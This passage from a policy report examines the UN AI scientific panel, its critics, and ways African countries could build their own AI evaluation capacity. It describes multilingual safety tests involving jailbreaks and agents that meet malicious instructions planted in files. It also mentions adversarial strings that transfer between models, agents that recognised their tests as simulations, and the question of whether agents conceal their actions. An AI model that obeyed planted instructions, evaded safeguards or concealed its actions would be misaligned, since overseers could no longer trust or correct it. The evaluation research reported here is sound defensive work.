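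### Criticisms of the panels

Soon after the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published an argument against creating any international assessment panel for AI. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* relays complaints that the IPCC is too pessimistic, pressures scientists to conform, and lets governments fill author teams with people who share their ideology. It also warns that a panel for AI could end up approving models before they go on sale.

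Other critics find the IPCC too optimistic, so the charge of pessimism is at least disputed. Governments had limited scope to stack the UN panel, since anyone could apply and no country has more than two members. The panel also has no regulatory powers. Government control over the release of models did begin in June 2026, but the US Commerce Department imposed it without involving an international panel.

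The worry about conformity is harder to dismiss, and critics with very different politics share it. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel was supposed to document both agreement and disagreement, but its first report presents a smooth consensus. Forty experts from different disciplines must have disagreed about something, and readers cannot tell what. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method for settling disputes, records of its deliberations, and members' competing views, which can be stated briefly, as the Irish dissent shows.

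They also ask why the report gives so much attention to frontier models and catastrophic risks, and less to the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems. They do not doubt the members' integrity, but the emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members, and the report does not explain how the panel ranked its topics. They think the panel also undervalued rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's regulations on algorithms, by concentrating on the weaknesses of untested ones.

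Funding and staffing raise further doubts about the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool so that no government's money is linked to a particular output. They also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The UN's digital technologies office, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the secretariat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and preferred to draw on several UN agencies.

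In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working toward "human-defined objectives". The UN panel defines them as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of the people who design them. Salvaggio argues that policymakers who adopt this wording will overlook developers' responsibility. The definition does omit developers, but the panel addresses human decisions elsewhere. In its report, it identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of some harms, as Salvaggio acknowledges. In its brief on Hugging Face, it criticises security practices and training methods, which people choose.

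Defenders of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have mostly emphasised its purpose. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, published on the day of the report's release, contrasts a panel created by all 193 UN members with a G7 meeting where heads of state sat with technology executives. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, says the co-chairs see the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. These are good reasons to have a panel, but they do not explain why this one has not published its members' interests. The panel has a better answer to Tucker and colleagues' question about whether governments filter its findings, as it states that it had full discretion over the report's content.

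### Lessons for a panel on drug resistance

Antimicrobial resistance provides a check on which parts of the IPCC's experience are specific to climate. It develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that doctors and farmers use against them. In 2024, UN member states called for an independent panel on the subject. To advise on the panel's design, Hughes and colleagues combined years of research on the IPCC with new discussions involving 14 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it.

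They drew two main lessons: a panel should from the beginning involve the people who will have to act on its findings, and it should help low- and middle-income countries take a real part. Both lessons carry over because they concern how governments and committees work, which is much the same whether the subject is bacteria or greenhouse gases. A travel fund, for instance, is useful for either. But one participant, the researcher Yulia Yamineva, warned that letting everyone in does not automatically mean everyone will take part.

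The choice of government department also matters for panels on other subjects, for the same reason. Most of the IPCC's national contacts work in environment or climate departments or weather services, and their influence over other ministries varies. A panel on drug resistance has to reach health and agriculture ministries. An AI panel could easily end up dealing with a digital ministry that has little say over policing, employment or trade.

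Hughes and colleagues also show that a panel with balanced leadership can still have unbalanced staffing. Each IPCC working group has co-chairs from both a developed and a developing country, but nearly all the support staff have worked at the developed-country co-chair's institution, so that institution's ideas and contacts have tended to dominate the report. The International AI Safety Report could have the same problem, because Britain's AI safety institute has provided its secretariat.

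The lessons about participation would also apply to AI, but panels would not get evidence in the same way. A hospital laboratory in Lagos can test whether local infections still respond to a drug, and a panel needs that result because nobody in Geneva can produce it. Nigerian researchers can also test how a closed AI model behaves in Hausa, but only while the developer lets them use it.

### Accuracy, legitimacy and capacity

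How balanced membership affects accuracy depends on the kind of balance. If the IPCC replaced half of a chapter's authors, and the chapter was about past temperatures, the estimates would barely change, because the new authors would have the same measurements. Any conclusion the UN panel reached about the risk of losing control of AI would rely much more on judgement, so replacing half its members beforehand might change it a great deal. A mix of opinions about AI risk therefore matters more for this question than a mix of nationalities. The UN panel's published selection criteria include discipline, region, gender and level of development, but not a range of views, which the IPCC's rules for author teams do include.

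Regional balance can improve a panel's accuracy on questions that people in some places are more likely to ask, such as how safely a model answers in a language with little written text online. But it does not help members judge a closed model that none of them can examine.

Balanced membership helps most with legitimacy. Developing countries have members on the panel, and 117 governments voted for the appointments. But more than 70 UN members did not vote, and the opposition included the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers. An American developer that disliked a finding could point out that its government rejects the panel. The panel could still influence the European Commission, which has legal powers over models on the EU market, and governments that buy AI for public services. Governments will discuss the panel's next annual report in New York in May 2027, which will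 be a better test of its standing.

The claims about capacity are the least convincing. According to Euronews (2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Member states now receive the same report, which is an improvement on Liberia's position in 1982. But the panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A regulator in Malawi can read that an AI agent may conceal its actions, but has no laboratory to test whether the agent used in the country's hospitals does so.

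The IPCC has no formal role in building capacity either, but its review process builds capacity when governments have to find people who can comment on the drafts. The UN panel lost this benefit when it became independent of governments. Asking each government to comment on the next report would at least give ministries a reason to hire or train someone who can understand it.

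## Training, fair research partnerships and local institutions

To test the AI agent in a hospital, a regulator in Malawi needs someone who can design the test, get permission to run it and still be employed when the developer releases a new version. In climate science and health, rich countries have tried to build this capacity by training researchers, setting terms for joint projects and paying for local institutions.

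### Training for a job that exists

In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities. Health workers traced 894 people who might have caught it and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms. Twenty people fell ill and eight died, but the outbreak was over within three months. Many of the tracers had trained in Nigeria's Field Epidemiology Training Program.

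These programmes now exist in dozens of countries and usually last two years. Trainees spend about a quarter of their time in class and the rest investigating real outbreaks for a health ministry. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has helped countries set them up since 1980. It reports that about 80% of graduates go on to work for their ministries, though it is assessing programmes it sponsors. Nigeria also borrowed staff and an emergency centre from its polio campaign, but its ministry did have trained people to send.

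CIRCLE, a British climate programme, spent about £50,000 per fellow on training, including support for the fellows' universities. From 2014 it spent about £5 million in total on roughly 100 African researchers, who each visited another African institution for a year.

Training adds to a country's capacity only if graduates can use it there. The epidemiologists could use theirs because the ministry had work for them before the course began. A graduate in AI evaluation also needs a paid job, as well as computing power and permission to test models.

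Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power, according to a 2024 UN estimate cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Many rely on free credits from the companies whose models they study. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published terms of these credit programmes and found none that renews automatically. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, depended on support from five short-term sources.

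Firms abroad can also hire graduates away. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. The estimate is based on people who published at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. The figure for 2019 was 55%, so emigration may have been falling. Hardly anyone in Malawi publishes at NeurIPS, so these figures are weak evidence about emigration from there. Pay is an obvious reason to move. One year's pay for a researcher among the top 1% in American industry would have funded more than 25 CIRCLE fellowships.

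Few evaluators could earn that much. Companies pay the most for people who can build better models, and probably much less for someone who knows how Chichewa speakers describe a fever to a chatbot. A course in evaluation may therefore lose fewer graduates than a course in model building. But companies can also hire remotely, so a researcher can stay in Blantyre and still not work for the government.

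The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggests regional residencies, joint doctorates with leading universities, and technical secondments for regulators. Secondments are the most similar to the epidemiology programmes, because a regulator who spends six months at another country's AI safety institute already has a job to return to. A joint doctorate may produce a better researcher, but it also introduces that researcher to foreign employers. A government that can afford only one of these should probably choose secondments.

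### Who can enforce a fair partnership

Foreign scientists have often collected samples in poor countries and published the results without local colleagues, as the German team did in Liberia. Ethics committees, funders and journals can each stop this at a different point. A committee can refuse permission before anyone collects data, and many want a local investigator on the project. Kenya expects foreign researchers to affiliate with a Kenyan institution before it licenses their work. A funder can set terms for the grant and stop paying. A journal can only reject the finished paper, but that is a serious threat to people whose careers depend on publication. In 2022 a *Lancet* editor said the journal was rejecting papers that used African data without acknowledging African collaborators.

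H3Africa, a genetic research programme, shows how funders can give local scientists control of research. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome foundation spent about $176 million on it over ten years from 2012. They gave grants directly to African institutions, whose scientists led the projects and had a period to analyse their data before others could use it. In a 2020 paper, Ananyo Choudhury of the University of the Witwatersrand and colleagues described more than three million previously unreported genetic variants, which they found in the genomes of 426 people. An American laboratory did much of the sequencing, so sequencing capacity moved to Africa more slowly than control of the research did.

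Partnership rules work when someone controls something researchers need, such as a permit, a grant or a place in a journal. Frontier developers often need none of these, because they can fund their own studies and publish them on their own websites. OpenAI did this in 2025 with HealthBench, a test of how well models answer medical questions. Researchers at Qhala, a Kenyan company, and their colleagues later criticised it for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. OpenAI had consulted doctors from many countries, but no outside journal or ethics committee could make it change the test before release.

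Academic benchmarks are easier to influence because their authors want to publish at conferences. Adan and colleagues describe two medical studies that show what a publication rule would need to cover. In the first, a team in Barcelona tested an image model on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten co-authors came from African institutions, all credited with collecting images, but none had a documented part in the design or analysis. A journal that checked only for local authors would have passed the paper. To detect the problem, it would have needed to check what each author did.

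The second study, by a team from Georgia Tech and Google Research, tested language models on herbal remedies from ten African countries. It had no authors at African institutions. It took its information from published papers and WHO guidance, so there were no samples or patients for an African ethics committee to protect. A rule about collecting local data would not have covered the project, though a conference could still have asked who checked the remedies.

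Local researchers who build language datasets have bargaining power until they publish, because they can withhold the data. After that, they depend on the licence. The Lacuna Fund, which helped to pay for IrokoBench, requires its grantees to make their data open. This helps a student in Kampala who couldn't afford to buy the data, but it also gives the data free to developers that could. The Nwulite Obodo licence, written for African datasets, lets people in developing countries use data freely and asks others for something in return, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer that doesn't disclose its training data.

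Data labelling falls mostly outside research ethics because labellers work for a client and nobody expects to list them as authors. Courts have more influence over this work than journals do. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators who had worked for a contractor to pursue a case against Meta in Kenya. Such a ruling can improve pay and conditions, but it doesn't give workers a say in what a developer tests.

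Partnership rules can still work for academic research on AI, provided they cover design and analysis as well as authorship. They have very little influence over a developer's own tests unless a government requires local participation before it buys the product.

### An institution that outlasts its first grant

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, Christian Happi's team at Redeemer's University in Nigeria, which had an H3Africa grant, helped to confirm the first case in Lagos. That year the World Bank approved $150 million for 19 research centres at African universities, including Happi's, with up to $8 million for each. The bank paid the money over about five years as the centres met targets such as training students and earning outside income. In March 2020 Happi's centre published Africa's first genome of the Covid-19 virus, about three days after receiving the sample. The centre was one of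 the most successful of the 19, so its results are not typical of such grants.

The centre lasted because it had permanent staff, its own equipment and more than one funder. African AI evaluation has almost none of this. Adan and colleagues examined twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that all ran on temporary resources. Only two had African researchers in control of both the evaluation's design and the computers, money and model access it needed. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tests speech recognition, ran one. South African universities ran the other, collecting more than 115,000 tweets in five languages to test whether models could recognise sentiment.

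The researchers in charge of both could also work most independently. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. More usefully, they found that teams that controlled only the design had at most partial independence.

### Evaluating a model costs far less than training one

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, engineers who can keep them working together, and enormous amounts of data. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that the most expensive training runs would cost $1 billion by 2027. An evaluator has to write good questions, run the model, score its answers and work out how much of the result could be due to chance. For many tests, knowledge of medicine or a local language is more useful than experience building models.

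Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on high-end processors, which would cost less than $100 at a rental price of a few dollars an hour. The ultrasound study ran on a single consumer graphics card. Salaries cost far more than computing for tests like these.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that limited computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. Both claims can be true. If a model runs on its developer's computers, an outsider pays only for each question and answer. But an agent may use the model hundreds of times in one task, and a thorough evaluation repeats many tasks. Studying a large model's internal workings requires computers with enough memory to hold the whole model. Time horizons like METR's also cost more to measure as models improve, because the tasks get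 longer.

An evaluation institute can therefore start small, but it will need a larger budget to keep up with the strongest agents. A country with a few million dollars could run a respectable programme of language and safety tests, though even a hundred times that amount would not be enough to train a frontier model.

### New institutes in Kenya and India

An index used by Segun and colleagues records activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, by governments or anyone else, in only 11 of 41 African countries. Kenya was the only country with all three types of activity: a government policy, government action and work by outside groups. The index's evidence stops in November 2023, so it leaves out later work such as South Africa's draft policy of 2024.

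In August 2025, Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya belonged to the international network of institutes. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues described a Kenyan institute with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no public record of computing power of its own. The two papers share two authors, so the difference probably reflects either what Kenya has built since the first paper or what counts as an institute. India announced an institute in January 2025 that spreads its work across universities and other partners, but it has not taken part in the network's published tests.

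Segun and colleagues want one institute for all of Africa. It would test models developed there, study regional risks and try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. They also propose policy based on human rights, public education about AI, and a system to detect deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages. Their proposed annual African Union forum would have an initial mandate of at least ten years, longer than most research grants last.

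A shared institute makes sense because many African countries could not afford a full team of their own. But it would have to choose which languages to test first, and if it were based in Nairobi or Cape Town, its staff might know little about hospitals in Malawi. Small national teams could write the tests and check the answers while the shared institute ran the models. The international network has already tried a similar division of work.

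### Joint tests in several languages

The network has published three joint exercises:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models working as agents |
| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Test | General benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
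| Main result | Much better scores in English than in Yoruba or Swahili | Acceptable answers averaged 85% for one model and 74% for the other | Agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average |
| Kenya's recorded role | None | Checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili | Wrote ten tasks, translated, checked and analysed |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, which Singapore's institute led. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, and Singapore ran them all and had another AI model judge the answers. People who knew each language then checked the model's judgements, and the results use the human verdict wherever the two disagreed.

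Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of those prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one case, somebody had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical issues but also explained what the test required. The AI judge accepted the answer, but the human reviewer did not.

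Local knowledge also exposed bad questions that even a perfect translation would not have fixed. One prompt was meant to get the models to violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so copying the poem there was legal.

These results are only indicative, because most came from a single run and few people checked each language. Vij and colleagues say the main purpose was to improve testing methods.

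The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which can answer questions and also use tools such as email and banking software. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and information leaks, and Britain led a separate set on cybersecurity. Some tasks were harmful requests. In others the request was harmless, but the agent might come across a malicious instruction in a file or have to notice that a message contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

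An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly, so the low pass rates don't mean that the agents did harm in more than half of the tasks. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. The average pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only one of the two agents did better in English than in other languages overall. A few agents also identified the setting as a simulation, so they might have behaved differently with real bank accounts.

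The AI judges did worse than in February, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on such a judge would save money on reviewers but get its least reliable results in the languages where it had the least other evidence.

Newer agents still do worse outside English. Costa-jussà (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, tested seven agents in ten other languages and found success rates 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English. Larger models did not close the gap. Costa-jussà works for Meta. The test measured whether agents could complete tasks, not whether they were safe. It relied mainly on machine translation, and experts checked only part of it, so poor translations may explain some of the gap.

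Kenya's part in the joint tests grew from checking answers to writing tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Among the institutes that weren't leading an exercise, only Kenya's and France's wrote new tasks for the agents. But the published records don't show Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and set the rules for scoring them.

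Poverty doesn't fully explain this, since Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model either. Kenya and Canada may both have preferred to specialise. But Canada has plenty of other places to run a test, whereas Kenya's institute may not be able to repeat one without Singapore's help.

Adan and colleagues suggest that every participant should lead part of an exercise, get direct access to the models and keep the right to use the tests afterwards. This would slow the exercises at first, because new teams make mistakes and Singapore would have to support several sets of software. But Kenya could then check a new version of a model without waiting for the next international exercise.

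### What open-weight models can teach

Open-weight models solve part of the access problem. A laboratory in Nairobi can download one, keep patients' records on its own computers and rerun a test years later on exactly the same model. It can also train the model further on Kiswahili medical advice and test whether this weakens the model's safeguards.

Running a model costs money even if its weights are free to download. At one byte each, Gemma 2's 27 billion weights take up 27 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights would need at least thirteen such processors just to hold them. University laboratories therefore tend to study small models even when a larger one is open.

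The best open-weight models are currently some months behind the strongest commercially available closed models, and further behind companies' unreleased models. At the UN AI Panel's doubling times, a six-month lag would mean the closed model could handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. Researchers who find that an open model can't help someone attack a power grid therefore can't conclude the same about the best closed model.

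Some findings carry over from open to closed models, but it is hard to know in advance which ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same attacks worked on GPT-3.5 for most of the requests, but on Claude 2 for only about 2%. Research on open models can help researchers decide what to test on a closed model, but they still need to run the tests. They also need deeper access from the company to answer questions about the closed model's filters and monitoring.

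Open weights also help people who want to remove a model's safeguards and do harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the developer cannot see or stop this. The danger grows as open models become more capable. A developer could reasonably release a model that is useful for studying Kiswahili but withhold one that gives strong help with biological weapons. Researchers who need the second model could study it on secure computers, but they would then depend on the developer's permission again.

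### The mRNA hub in South Africa

African vaccine makers faced a similar lack of cooperation during the Covid-19 pandemic. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body genetic instructions to make part of a virus, which it then learns to recognise. Moderna and Pfizer sold most of their early doses to rich countries. In June 2021 the WHO chose Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries how to make it. The Medicines Patent Pool, a Geneva organisation that negotiates licences for medicines, handled fundraising and legal matters.

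The WHO had hoped that the original manufacturers would help, but according to *A passion to change the landscape and drive a renaissance*, neither Moderna nor Pfizer cooperated, so the hub had to work out the process without them. *‘Our project, your problem?’* reports that the hub produced a vaccine candidate within six months. Scientists at Stanford had already published the genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine, which they had read from the remains of used vials. Outside experts also advised Afrigen, including, according to *From lab to mass production*, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health who had done some of the early research on mRNA vaccines.

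Afrigen made a candidate in the laboratory relatively quickly, but South Africa's medicines regulator did not certify the company to make material for early clinical trials until May 2026, almost five years after the project began. Cullinan (2026), in *‘Failure was Never an Option’*, reports that Afrigen was the first African facility to get such a certificate for biological products. It has passed its technology to 15 partners, who are working on products against diseases including dengue and cancer.

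The hub's original budget was €92 million over five years, and *South Africa Covid-19 mRNA Vaccine Technology Transfer Hub* records that about €52 million had been raised at an early stage. The Medicines Patent Pool (2025) wants the second phase, which runs from 2026 to 2030, to create lasting production in at least ten countries, able to supply up to 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic. That will depend on customers, and Cullinan points out that the new manufacturers will probably charge more than the large drug companies, so governments will have to decide whether a local supply is worth the extra cost. Health Policy Watch's *WHO's mRNA Vaccine Hub Faces 'Uncertainty and Structural Weaknesses'* reports a 2024 warning that the hub might leave the existing system largely unchanged.

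The hub still achieved far more than the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), which relied on companies to volunteer. The WHO opened the pool in May 2020 so that owners of vaccines, tests and treatments could license their technology and share manufacturing know-how. Nearly 45 governments endorsed it, according to the WHO's *What is C-TAP*, but governments didn't own most of the technology. The first licence, for an antibody test from Spain's national research council, came in November 2021. The US National Institutes of Health added 11 technologies in May 2022, according to the Medicines Patent Pool.

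No private company contributed to the pool until the Taiwanese vaccine maker Medigen signed a licence in July 2023. Medical Xpress' *Pharma firm, labs share tech for COVID research equity* (2023) reported the deal that August, more than three years after the pool opened and after the WHO had declared the global emergency over. Moderna and Pfizer never joined. The pool offered them little in return for giving up a competitive advantage.

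An AI institute could follow Afrigen's example in building skills. Evaluation methods are widely published, experienced testers are often willing to teach them, and trainees can practise on open-weight models, all without any developer's agreement. But Afrigen succeeded by making a vaccine that did the same job as Moderna's. An evaluator who wants to know whether Anthropic's latest model conceals its actions has to examine that model, because building a similar one in Cape Town would not answer the question, even if somebody could afford to do it.

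The institute would also need customers or a permanent public budget once its first grant ended. A joint purchasing contract could supply the customers by requiring every company that sells AI to the member governments to pay for tests in languages such as Chichewa.
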